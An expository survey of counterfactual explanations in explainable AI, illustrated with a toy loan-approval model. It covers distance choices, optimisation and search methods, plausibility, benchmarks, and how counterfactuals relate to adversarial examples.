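# Explaining a single prediction of a machine learning model: the smallest change that alters it, and how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers

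## What it means to explain one prediction

Explaining a single prediction means saying why a trained machine learning model gave a particular output for a particular case, such as why a bank's software turned down an applicant or why a filter blocked a web page. This work belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of automated systems understandable to people. The two main kinds of explanation are the smallest change to the case that would have altered the output, and a simple model that imitates the complicated one in a region around the case.

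### A model as a function

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as approve and reject. It receives each case, or instance, as a list x of feature values. A feature is one recorded property, such as an income, a body temperature, or the presence of a word. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as a function f that takes a list of d numbers and returns a single number. They assume nothing about the internals of f, which may be a deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees. Training determines f by adjusting it until its outputs fit a set of past cases.

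The model outputs a score, often the estimated probability that the case belongs to a certain class. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold. Cases that score at or above it go into one class and the rest go into the other. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class switches. It is a line or curve when there are two features, and although nobody can draw it when there are two thousand, every instance still falls on one side of it.

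Suppose two people apply to a lender that records three features: income, debt and savings, all in thousands. The lender approves an application if income minus debt is at least 30, or if savings are at least 25.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Savings | Income minus debt (30 needed) | Savings (25 needed) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 12 | 10 | 26, short by 4 | short by 15 | Rejected |
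| B | 20 | 2 | 24 | 18, short by 12 | short by 1 | Rejected |

The rule fits the general form if one takes as the score the larger of the two margins:

s(x) = max(income − debt − 30, savings − 25)

with a threshold of zero. A scores −4 and B scores −1. The decision boundary has two flat pieces that meet at an edge. On one piece income minus debt is exactly 30, and on the other savings are exactly 25. A falls just short of the income piece and B just short of the savings piece, so the same decision from the same rule has a different explanation in each case.

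Real users would not see this rule. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives two reasons. The internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interconnected variables, which no layperson could reason about. The company that runs the model also has an interest in withholding the details, to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy and to stop applicants from gaming the system. The toy lender's rule is shown here only so that readers can check each explanation against it, which is seldom possible with real models.

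### One case or the whole model

*Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) separates explanations by scope. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over every possible input, while a local explanation covers its behaviour at one or a few chosen instances. For the toy lender, the one-sentence rule is a complete global explanation, and "Your savings were 1 short" is a local explanation that is right for B but useless to A.

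A global explanation would be preferable, but for a complicated model it may be impossible to compute in practice. Asher and colleagues add that for many purposes people only want to know about particular cases anyway. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other, concentrates on "everyday" explanations, which say why a particular event or decision occurred. He leaves general relationships mostly to one side because, he argues, users lose trust when they cannot follow the decisions they observe. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, find that the vast majority of research on smallest changes is also local, and count only one notable global contribution.

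A lender could avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read. Sarpong and Commey treat interpretability as a property of the model itself, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. Credit scoring took this approach. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, by Martens and Provost, says that regulation required every credit decision to be justifiable, often before the system went into use. In practice, only linear models (weighted sums of the features) with a handful of well-understood variables were accepted, even where nonlinear models predicted better.

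A model with a simple form can still be too large for anyone to understand. The document classifiers that Martens and Provost study treat each word or phrase as a variable, so they have tens of thousands to millions of variables. No one can take in a weighted sum with a hundred thousand terms, even though its form is simple.

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and add an explanation after training, which researchers call post hoc explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that a method for this should be model-agnostic. It should treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so that it also works on classifiers that haven't been invented yet. But because a post hoc explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about the model. A weighted sum of four terms avoids this problem because the model itself serves as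 the explanation.

### The two kinds of answer

Wachter and colleagues illustrate the smallest-change answer with an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got one with an income of £45,000. A counterfactual is an altered input x′ for which the model gives a different, specified output. A counterfactual explanation states how x′ differs from x, and the difference is usually made as small as possible, in practice by solving an optimisation problem on a computer. Applicant A could be told that an income of 42 instead of 38 would have brought approval, and applicant B that savings of 25 instead of 24 would have. Both counterfactuals are valid, meaning that the model places the altered case in the desired class. A valid counterfactual may still not offer recourse, which is a change that the affected person could actually make to obtain a different decision.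 Applicant A, for example, cannot simply decide to have a pay rise of 4,000.

The other kind of answer is a local surrogate, a simple model, usually linear, that approximates the complicated model near one instance. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, which fits the surrogate to the model's outputs on many altered copies of the instance. In their opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu. For the toy lender, a surrogate fitted to the score close to A would give income a weight of +1, debt −1 and savings 0. Close to B, it would give savings +1 and the other two features 0.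 The surrogate's neighbourhood is the region it is fitted on, and its local fidelity is how closely it agrees with the model there.

These explanations answer different questions and are easy to confuse. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish explanations that answer "why" (which factors led to this decision?) from those that answer "why not" (what would have changed it?). The weights around A show that debt counts against her exactly as much as income counts for her, which "an income of 42" leaves out. But the weights alone do not show that she was 4 short.

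### Where the ideas came from

The idea of a smallest change comes from philosophy, where a counterfactual is a sentence such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". Anyone who says this assumes that the room contains oxygen and the match is dry, but it is hard to state in general which background facts one may assume. In 1973, David Lewis addressed this problem using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. On his account, the sentence is true if the match lights in all of the worlds most similar to the actual one in which the speaker strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) dates Robert Stalnaker's version of the idea to 1968 and quotes an earlier statement by William Todd from 1964.

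Which worlds count as similar depends on the context. The encyclopedia entry illustrates this with an old example of W. V. Quine's. One can say that if Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, and each sounds right in some conversation. The same problem arises in machine learning. Asher and colleagues make Lewis's account computable by treating every possible input to the model as a world and replacing similarity between worlds with distance between inputs. Someone still has to choose the distance function, which measures how far x′ is from x and so determines which change counts as smallest. Engineers can't take that choice from philosophy, because, as Wachter and colleagues admit, philosophers have argued about such measures for decades without reaching a consensus.

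A separate line of philosophy concerns what people want when they ask why. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton considers a famine in India. A peasant attributes it to the drought, while a World Health Organization official attributes it to the government's failure to stock food reserves. Lipton suggests that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there is famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves may explain why there is famine in India rather than in other countries. The alternative after "rather than" is called the foil, and an explanation that works for one foil may fail for another.

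Applicant A could find this out by talking to her neighbours. Suppose the lender approved one neighbour who has the same debt and savings as she does but an income of 45, and another who has the same income and debt but savings of 30. The first differs from her only in income and the second only in savings, and both comparisons are sound.

Lipton thinks that comparisons with other people are often a substitute for an experiment nobody can perform, which is to compare a case with itself in a nearby world where things went differently. With a trained model we can do something very similar, such as changing A's income to 42, leaving everything else alone, and running the model again. But another of Lipton's worries still applies. The question of how the past would have been different if the outcome had been different is vague. If A had been approved, her income might have been 42, or her debt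 8, or her savings 25, and all three are valid counterfactuals.

Miller introduced this literature to AI researchers, most of whom, he wrote, did not know it. The first major finding he lists is that why-questions are contrastive. Another is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are content with one or two causes, which certain biases influence them to select. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper from the same project of joining the two fields, follows Lipton in arguing that the contrastive form helps engineers because a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one. Answering it only requires understanding the difference between two cases, and this can be done without knowing most of the causes.

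Computer scientists had meanwhile come to the subject on their own. Explanation was already a research topic in the 1970s with MYCIN, a system for diagnosing infectious diseases. Martens and Provost (2011), in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, a working paper, took up the decisions of statistical models trained on text. Their later journal article defines an explanation as a minimal set of words such that deleting all of them from the document changes its predicted class. One web page, for instance, would stop counting as adult content if it lost six words, among them "erotic", "adult" and, oddly, "welcome". (Adult sites often greet visitors with a notice that welcomes them and asks them to confirm their age.)

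LIME followed in 2016. A year later, Wachter and colleagues gave the counterfactual explanation its general definition: the model returned this score because certain variables had these values, and if those variables had taken certain other values, with all the rest constant, it would have returned a certain other score. They presented this as a new type of explanation, outside the existing classifications in both machine learning and law. That slightly overstates its novelty, because Martens and Provost's word sets already have the same form, with deletion as the only change allowed. Wachter and colleagues added the generality, the link to Lewis, and a case for giving such explanations to the people whom the decisions affect.

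### Who asks

The first audience is people subject to automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues set out three things an explanation might do for them: help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. On their reading in 2017, the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation and gave little support to any of these aims. Their proposal was attractive partly because it required little of companies, since a statement about A's income discloses nothing about the inside of the model.

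Developers can also use explanations to find faults that a model's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training, which would tempt most people to trust it. LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the model had learned to rely on an accident of the data set.

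Martens and Provost add managers and customers to the list. Their example is a service that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. Before releasing a model, a manager must understand the risk that it might block large numbers of harmless pages, and staff have to justify particular blocks to customers.

Auditors and regulators are the hardest to satisfy. The legal scholars whom Wachter and colleagues survey want to know the internal logic of decisions so that they can check for unlawful discrimination and settle who is liable. An auditor of the toy lender would need to know how it treats every possible applicant, not just A and B. Martens and Provost wrote that their explanations of individual cases were not intended for settings such as credit scoring, where someone must understand every decision the system could possibly make.

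## The smallest change that alters a prediction

Finding the smallest change is an optimisation problem. The model and the original input x stay fixed, and the task is to find, among all inputs x′ that get the desired output y′, the one closest to x under the distance function d:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = y′

For a classifier such as the toy lender, the condition is only that the score reaches the threshold, s(x′) ≥ 0.

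Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reserves the word "counterfactual" for the solution to this problem. In the looser and more common usage, the closest counterfactual is only the best one. Freiesleben points out that there may be several closest counterfactuals. There may also be none. If the lender approved only applicants whose income minus debt was strictly more than 30, an income of 42.1 would be enough for applicant A, and so would 42.01 and 42.001, but there would be no smallest sufficient income. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, avoid this by requiring the desired class to beat every other class by a small fixed margin.

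### The choice of distance

Applicant A is 4 short on income minus debt and 15 short on savings. The L1 distance, or Manhattan distance, adds up the sizes of all the changes. Raising her income by 4, cutting her debt by 4, and raising her income by 1 while cutting her debt by 3 all have an L1 distance of 4. These changes tie for smallest, but they amount to quite different advice.

The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Squaring makes one large change count more than two small ones with the same total. Income +4 alone still has a distance of 4, but income +2 together with debt −2 has a distance of √8, about 2.83, which is the smallest of any change that alters the prediction.

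Both distances count a thousand of income the same as a thousand of debt, even if applicants differ far more in income than in debt. One remedy is to divide each change by the typical spread of its feature. With spreads of 10 for income, 4 for debt and 12 for savings, the distance is 0.4 for raising income by 4, 1.0 for cutting debt by 4, and 1.25 for raising savings by 15, so the income and debt changes are no longer tied.

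| Distance function | Closest approved version of A | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Income +4, or debt −4, or any mixture that adds up to 4 | 4 |
| L2 | Income +2 and debt −2 | 2.83 |
| L1 divided by spreads | Income +4 | 0.40 |
| L2 divided by spreads | Income +3.45 and debt −0.55 | 0.37 |
| L0 (number of features changed) | Any sufficient change to income, debt or savings alone | 1 |

For any linear model the answer follows from a short formula. Suppose the score is a weighted sum with weights w, and x falls short of the threshold by m. Under L1, the cheapest option is to change only the feature with the largest weight (ignoring its sign), by m divided by that weight. Under L2, every feature with a non-zero weight moves at once, in proportion to its weight:

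x′ = x + m·w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Close to A the weights are (1, −1, 0) and m is 4, which gives back income +2 and debt −2. In a model with a thousand weighted features, the L2 answer would be a thousand small adjustments, which is useless as advice. This is the main reason why methods that write explanations for people tend to use L1.

### The 2017 objective

Most models have no such formula. Wachter and colleagues therefore rewrote the problem in a form that ordinary training software can handle:

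min over x′, max over λ:  λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

This search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input x′, the reverse of training. The first term is the squared difference between the model's output and the target, the second is the distance between x′ and the original input, and λ sets the weight of the first relative to the second. If the output for x′ differs from the target, raising λ makes the first term arbitrarily large, so only inputs that reach the target have a finite value after maximising over λ. The closest of these inputs has the lowest value, so in theory the formula is equivalent to the original problem.

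In practice the search solves for x′ with a modest λ, raises λ, solves again, and stops once the output is close enough to the target. For applicant A, take the lender's score as f, zero as the target, and L1 divided by spreads as the distance. Raising her income by an amount a gives an objective of

λ(a − 4)² + a/10

and the lowest point is at a = 4 − 1/(20λ). With λ = 0.01 the formula gives a negative number, which means that moving costs more than it gains and her income stays at 38. With λ = 0.1 the answer is a rise of 3.5, with λ = 1 it is 3.95, and with λ = 10 it is 3.995. The rise approaches 4 from below and never reaches it, so the lender would still reject every one of these altered applicants. Someone has to aim slightly beyond the threshold or check the result at the end. In a second example, on diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues asked what would give each woman a risk score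 of 0.5, and the counterfactuals they printed had scores of 0.51.

The minimisation follows the gradient, the rate at which the objective changes with each feature. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard optimiser for neural networks, and reported that any optimiser able to train the model seemed to work equally well. All such methods move towards lower values of the objective and can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest. Suppose the search for A begins at savings of 24. The savings margin is then −1 and the income margin −4, so only savings affect the score, and the search stops at savings just below 25. The size of this change is about 1.25, three times that of the income change.

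For this reason Wachter and colleagues start the search from many random points and keep the best result. Restarts make a bad answer less likely, but no number of them proves that a closer counterfactual doesn't exist. (The rejected results have a use, since the answer about savings may be worth telling A anyway.)

### Law-school grades under three distances

Wachter and colleagues recommend the L1 distance, with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), as a sensible first choice. For five applicants with incomes of 20, 30, 35, 45 and 90, the median is 35, the distances from it are 15, 5, 0, 10 and 55, and the median of those distances is 10. If the richest applicant earned 900 instead of 90, the MAD would still be 10, while the standard deviation, the more usual measure of spread, would increase greatly. When more than half of all cases share the same value,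 as often happens with yes/no features, the MAD is zero and the division is impossible.

They used data about American law students to test the effect of the distance function. A small neural network predicted each student's first-year grades from race, grade average before law school, and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They asked what would have to be different for the model to predict exactly average grades. The model predicted below-average grades for one student, who had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. It predicted above-average grades for another, who had 3.7 and 48.0, so for that student they asked what would lower the prediction.

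| Distance function | Student with 2.7 and 18.3 | Student with 3.7 and 48.0 |
|---|---|---|
| L2, not normalised | Grade average 8.4, LSAT 20.6 | Grade average −1.6, LSAT 45.9 |
| L2, normalised by standard deviation | Grade average 2.9, LSAT 34.1 | Grade average 3.5, LSAT 33.1 |
| L1, normalised by MAD | Grade average 2.7 (unchanged), LSAT 34.9 | Grade average 3.7 (unchanged), LSAT 32.4 |

American grade averages usually go no higher than about 4, so neither 8.4 nor −1.6 is possible. The model is the same in every row. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than LSAT scores, so without normalisation a jump of nearly six grade points counts as a smaller change than a jump of sixteen LSAT points. Normalising gives possible numbers, and switching to L1 leaves only one change. With an LSAT score of 34.9, the model would have predicted an average result.

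Race caused a separate problem because the data set codes it as 0 or 1, but the optimiser treated it as an ordinary number and produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the closer result. That works for one yes/no feature, but twenty would require about a million runs, one for each combination.

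### Few changes, and several answers

An explanation can also contain changes that contribute nothing. Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, require a counterfactual to be irreducible, meaning that no part of the change would be enough without the rest. The word sets of Martens and Provost meet the same requirement. Asher and colleagues define irreducibility and minimal distance separately. An irreducible change can be larger than necessary. For example, raising A's income by 20 is irreducible because it changes only one feature, but it is five times more than she needs. The closest change under L1 or L2 is always irreducible, because if part of it were enough, that part alone would be closer.

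Meulemeester and colleagues describe a credit-card applicant whom a model rejects with a score of 0.2, when approval requires 0.5. The score would be 0.95 if the applicant were 28 instead of 20 and had a salary of $4,000 instead of $1,200. Neither change is enough alone, so the pair is irreducible, but a score so far above the threshold suggests that smaller changes to the same two features would probably be enough. Their own contribution is a way to measure how much each change matters. They average what each change adds to the score over every subset of the changes, which gives 53.3% for salary and 46.7% for age.

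Sparsity refers to how few features change. Pascual-Triana, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic Counterfactuals (ONB-MACF)*, find no firm consensus on the right number but repeat a recommendation of one to three. Sparsity also differs from irreducibility. Raising A's income by 2 and lowering her debt by 2 is irreducible, since either change alone leaves her at 28, but it is not the sparsest option, since a different single change would be enough.

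A single counterfactual, however close, may depend on something the person cannot change. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving several that differ from one another. Applicant A could then choose between changing her income, her debt or her savings. The best-known method for this is DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which optimises a set of counterfactuals together. Most counterfactuals in a diverse set are further from the original input than the closest one. Pascual-Triana and colleagues note that DiCE sometimes chooses poor directions for a user who wants only one explanation.

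### Searching without gradients

Computing gradients requires access to the inside of the model, and some models, such as decision trees, have no useful gradients because their output stays flat and then jumps. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) presents Growing Spheres, a method that needs only the model's predictions and no training data. It measures the size of a change from x to x′ as the L2 distance plus a constant γ times the number of changed features, and reduces the two parts one after the other.

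The method first draws many random points from a small ball around x. If any of them belongs to another class, the ball may reach past the nearest boundary, so the method halves the radius and tries again until every point shares x's class. It then draws points from thin shells, each further out than the last, until at least one point falls in another class, and keeps the closest such point. This point usually differs from x in every feature, so the second step resets features to their original values one at a time, starting with the smallest change, and stops just before the class would switch back.

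Laugel and colleagues describe Growing Spheres as a heuristic that approximates the solution, and applicant A's case shows how it can miss a better one. Suppose the first approved point changes income by +3.6, debt by −0.5 and savings by +0.3. Resetting savings keeps the approval, so the method undoes that change. Resetting debt would leave income minus debt at 29.6 and bring back the rejection, so the method stops with two changes. With γ = 1 and each feature measured in units of its spread, the objective to be minimised is about 2.38 for this answer, but 1.40 for raising income by 4 and changing nothing else. The method cannot reach that second answer because it only resets features and never pushes one further to make up for another. The approximation also gets worse with many features, because most random directions then miss the nearest part of the boundary, and the shells have to grow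 well beyond it before a point lands on the other side.

The results are still readable. Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from 58 features whether an online article would get more than 1,400 shares. The model's prediction for one article, "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders", would have changed from unpopular to popular if the least popular article it referred to had 2,016 more shares and a measure of its keywords' popularity had been 913 higher. Across 11,893 test articles, no explanation changed more than 17 features, and 80% changed nine or fewer. These figures measure only sparsity, and Laugel and colleagues did not compare the distances with the true minimum.

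Evolutionary algorithms also need no gradients. They keep a population of altered copies of x, change them at random, and retain the better ones over many generations. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, use one because several goals matter at once, and they consider it arbitrary to combine them with weights such as 0.8 and 0.2. A common alternative is to drop a candidate only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. For A, income +4 changes one feature at a distance of 0.40 (L2, with each feature divided by its spread), and the mixture of income and debt changes two at 0.37, so both are kept. Savings +15 is dropped because it also changes one feature, but at a distance of 1.25.

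This can leave the user with many remaining candidates. Doyle-Finch and Freitas instead rank the goals and move on to the next one only when two candidates are nearly equal on the current one. If distance comes first and differences below 0.05 count as a tie, then distances of 0.37 and 0.40 are tied, so the algorithm chooses by sparsity and A is told only about her income. They compared their algorithm with an established one in 15 settings, combining three types of model with five data sets. Theirs was clearly better at producing valid counterfactuals and about equal on the other three goals. Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

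### Solvers that guarantee the minimum

Whether a guarantee is possible depends mostly on the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, calls the problem straightforward for linear models and computationally challenging for deep neural networks and large collections of trees. *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (2023) covers the two standard linear classifiers, which turn weighted sums into probabilities, and claims solutions that are probably as efficient as possible. With the usual logarithmic loss and squared L2 distance, the objective for these models is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so moving downhill always finds the minimum.

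Tree ensembles, which include random forests, need a different approach. Each tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40, until it reaches a leaf with a score, and the ensemble adds up the scores of all its trees. Suppose the trees test income only at 30, 40 and 55. Incomes of 41 and 54 then give the same test results, so changing one to the other cannot alter the prediction. For an applicant who earns 38, the only changes in income worth considering are to just above 40, to just above 55, or down to 30. The search therefore only has to choose one interval for each feature, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs.

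With 14 features and 20 thresholds on each, there are more than a billion billion combinations of intervals. Khouna and colleagues use a constraint solver, a program that rules out large groups of combinations by logic without trying them individually. The solver must choose one interval for each feature and one leaf in each tree. Every leaf must agree with the chosen intervals, and the trees together must predict the desired class. The size of a feature's change is the distance from its original value to the nearest edge of the chosen interval. When the solver finishes, it has examined or ruled out every combination, so its result is provably the smallest change.

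Khouna and colleagues compared their solver with three other exact approaches on ten data sets and three types of ensemble, and it performed best overall. An approach based on MaxSAT, which expresses the problem as true-or-false statements, did particularly well on ensembles in which each tree casts a single vote. Mixed-integer linear programming, the previous state of the art, remained competitive in some settings where the same encoded model is reused for many queries.

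Exactness matters because heuristics can make large errors. Khouna and colleagues cite cases where heuristics recommended changes more than ten times larger than necessary. They also warn that the errors can be uneven, so that one applicant gets nearly the smallest change and another gets one far more burdensome than she needs. Neither applicant could tell from the explanation how close her recommended change was to the smallest one.

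For neural networks, a fast search is usually the practical option. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) looks for the closest "flip point", a point exactly on the decision boundary, and reports that on its examples the search took less than a second on a 2017 laptop. But because a neural network's boundary can bend in complicated ways, a fast search may return a point that is closer to the input than the boundary points around it, but not the closest overall.

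A change proven to be the smallest is smallest only under the distance function given to the solver. An exact solver using unnormalised L2 would have returned something like the grade average of 8.4 and proved that nothing closer exists under that distance.

### The same calculation as an attack

Computer security researchers had been solving this optimisation problem for years to find adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In one well-known case, a classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Attackers search for a small change that alters the output, the same search that the 2017 objective defines, and Wachter and colleagues call the typical adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name".

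They nevertheless see two differences. Standard attacks make tiny changes to very many features, while an explanation should change only a few. Attacks on images also tend to produce inputs slightly outside the range of real pictures. According to Freiesleben, Browne and Swift reply that neither difference is a matter of definition. They argue that a poor distance function gives a less relevant counterfactual, but still a counterfactual, and that people have carried out real-world attacks with physical objects. They think the difference is whether the features mean anything to a person, since nobody can learn much from a list of pixel values.

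Freiesleben disagrees with all of them. He argues that the model must get an adversarial example wrong, whereas it may get a counterfactual right or wrong. A perfect classifier, one that gives the true label for every input that has one, would therefore have no adversarial examples, because it makes no errors. It would still have counterfactuals, since a picture of a 3 has some nearest picture of a 9. The argument shows that the two concepts differ. In his loan example, a higher salary that would get the applicant the loan is an explanation, but getting the loan by claiming two more pets than she has is an attack.

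The criterion is hard to apply in the cases that matter most here. Knowing whether the model is wrong about applicant A with an income of 42 requires knowing whether that imaginary person would repay the loan. Freiesleben acknowledges that some inputs have no true label.

He adds a second, smaller difference, that an attack still works if it is somewhat larger than necessary, while a counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original input. Otherwise, he says, an explanation might include a change of gender that made no difference to the output, and the applicant would mistake it for a cause. This danger is real, but requiring irreducible changes is enough to prevent it.

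When the input is an image, a search for an explanation often produces an adversarial example by accident. Laugel and colleagues also applied Growing Spheres to a model that tells handwritten 8s from 9s. A person would expect the explanation to be opening or closing the lower loop. Many of the changed pixels were in that area, but the altered images were not proper digits, and one that the model now classified as an 8 would probably still look to a person like a smudged 9. Freiesleben argues that this happens because the training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The nearest input with a different label therefore usually lies where the model has seen no data, and the model's output there is unreliable.

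### Realistic inputs

Tabular data has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose applicant B, with an income of 20 and a debt of 2, wants to leave her savings unchanged. Her income minus her debt is 12 too low, and the closest solution under L2 is to raise income by 6 and cut debt by 6, which would leave her with a debt of −4. The lender's rule allows a negative debt, but no applicant has one.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a test based on the training data. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that never crosses the decision boundary connects it to a real training case that the model correctly puts in the counterfactual's class. An unjustified counterfactual sits in an isolated pocket, a small region that the model assigns to the desired class although no correctly classified training case lies in it. Such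 pockets are accidents of training, and a doctor given a counterfactual from one would be comparing her patient with a kind of patient for whom the training data provide no evidence.

To look for pockets, they drew a ball around each instance, reaching as far as the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class. They filled the ball with random points, kept those that the model put in the other class, and linked points close together into chains. If no chain led back to a training case, even after they widened the search, they counted the points as unjustified. Depending on the data set and model, between 29% and 81% of instances had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The 81% came from data on criminal reoffending, where on average 26.6% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

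A further experiment measured how often real methods return counterfactuals from these pockets. Laugel and colleagues took only instances where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, and ran three methods on them. Between 63% and 100% of the results were justified, depending on the method and data set. They emphasise the low end, but it comes from a small data set about iris flowers. On the reoffending data, the figure was at least 94% for every method. Growing Spheres had the lowest share of justified results, or tied for it, on every data set. This makes sense, because the closest counterfactual is the one most likely to result from a flaw in the model. Growing Spheres stops at the first point it finds across a boundary, while the other two methods tend to go further and so pass over small pockets.

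A justified input can still be unrealistic. The toy lender's approved region is all one piece, so a path inside it connects B's debt of −4 to a real approved applicant, and her impossible counterfactual counts as justified. Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals because each of its classes also occupies a single connected region, but like any other model, it would still accept a grade average of 8.4.

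Later methods therefore add limits to the optimisation. Khouna and colleagues require x′ to be actionable, meaning that it respects what the person can change, so age may rise but not fall and place of birth stays fixed. They also require it to be plausible, meaning that it resembles the data. They check this with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that separates unusual cases from the rest in only a few splits. Pascual-Triana and colleagues describe two other methods that use real cases directly. NICE copies feature values from a real member of the desired class into x until the prediction switches, and FACE searches for a route from x to the desired class that passes through real cases.

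A statistically plausible counterfactual can still conflict with what an expert knows. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) criticises existing methods that model plausibility from the data alone and give experts no way to enter their own constraints. *PAR* (2026), which tests a method for generating recourse on three data sets about income and credit, reports that more plausible counterfactuals often have to lie further from the original, and finds the same trade-off in competing methods.

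### Comparing the methods

Meulemeester and colleagues report that researchers had proposed more than 300 methods for generating counterfactuals by 2023. Until recently it was hard to tell which were good, because studies used different data, models and definitions. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran 14 of the methods under one protocol on a collection of 18 data sets. Most of the methods for explaining single cases reached perfect validity in their main comparison, so validity alone is no longer much help in choosing between them. The methods still differ in distance, sparsity, plausibility and computing time, and Furman and colleagues report trade-offs among these instead of a single ranking.

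A benchmark also has to choose a distance function. Furman and colleagues scale numerical features from 0 to 1 and use L2 for them, combined with a count of changes for categories. *FlowCF* (2026), which introduces a newer method for data that mix numbers and categories, divides numerical features by their standard deviations and uses L1. A method that optimises one of these measures has an advantage when scored by it. *FlowCF* also averages distance and sparsity over valid counterfactuals only. This is reasonable because an invalid counterfactual explains nothing, but a method can then improve its average distance by failing to find valid counterfactuals for the people furthest from the boundary.

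## What a minimal change shows and what it leaves open

The toy lender told applicant A that it would have approved her with an income of 42 instead of 38. She might draw any of the following conclusions, but only some are justified.

| Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| The lender's model rejects A as she is, and approves a version of her who earns 42 and is otherwise the same | Yes, for any valid counterfactual |
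| The model rejects every version of A that is closer to her than this one | Only if the search guarantees the minimum |
| The decision depended on her income | Yes, because no part of the change is superfluous |
| Her debt and savings made no difference | No |
| An income of 50 would also have been enough | Not without knowing more about the model |
| The lender will approve her once she earns 42 | No, because her other features or the model may have changed by then |
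| With an income of 42 she would be more likely to repay | No, because the explanation concerns the model's output and not her repayments |

### Two outputs and a region

Any valid counterfactual gives the model's output for x and its output for x′. These two facts are true however complicated the model is, and anyone who can run the model can check them.

An exact minimum adds a third fact, which covers infinitely many inputs. If x′ is the closest input that gets the desired class, then every input closer to x than x′ keeps the original class. Under L1 divided by spreads, A's closest counterfactual is at a distance of 0.40, so the lender rejects every closer version of her. With a spread of 12 for savings, this includes any version that differs only by having less than 4.8 more in savings. That is true but not very informative, since she would need 15 more to get approved from savings alone.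 The size of the region depends on the easiest way to get approved, so we can learn little from it about the harder ways.

A heuristic search doesn't support this third conclusion. If a search for A stopped at savings of 25, anyone who took this for the smallest change would wrongly conclude that the lender rejects the closer version of A with an income of 42.

The conclusion about dependence follows from irreducibility. Restoring any one changed feature of x′ to its original value makes the model predict the original class again. x′ and the restored input differ only in that feature but get different classes, so the model's output depends on it.

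This works for any irreducible change, minimal or not. For instance, changing income by +2 and debt by −2 shows that debt matters once A's income is 40, although cutting her debt by 2 would not have changed the prediction at her actual income.

### Features that the change leaves alone

A feature can matter to the prediction even if the minimal change leaves it the same. A's explanation includes neither her savings nor her debt, but savings of 25 or a debt of 8 would also have brought approval.

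Wachter and colleagues reported results from the law-school model for three white students and two black students. When they allowed race to take only its two real values, the search changed race to white for both black students under all three distance functions. With L1, one of them would have needed to be white and have an LSAT score of 33.5 instead of 28.0 to get an average prediction. The search never changed a white student's race. The same model made all five predictions, and it uses race, so a white student cannot conclude from her explanation that race played no part in her prediction.

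A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the person's treatment depends on race, but Wachter and colleagues note that this doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination, because the law sometimes accepts a justification. They also think statistical analysis of many decisions is probably a better way to find systematic bias than explaining individual ones.

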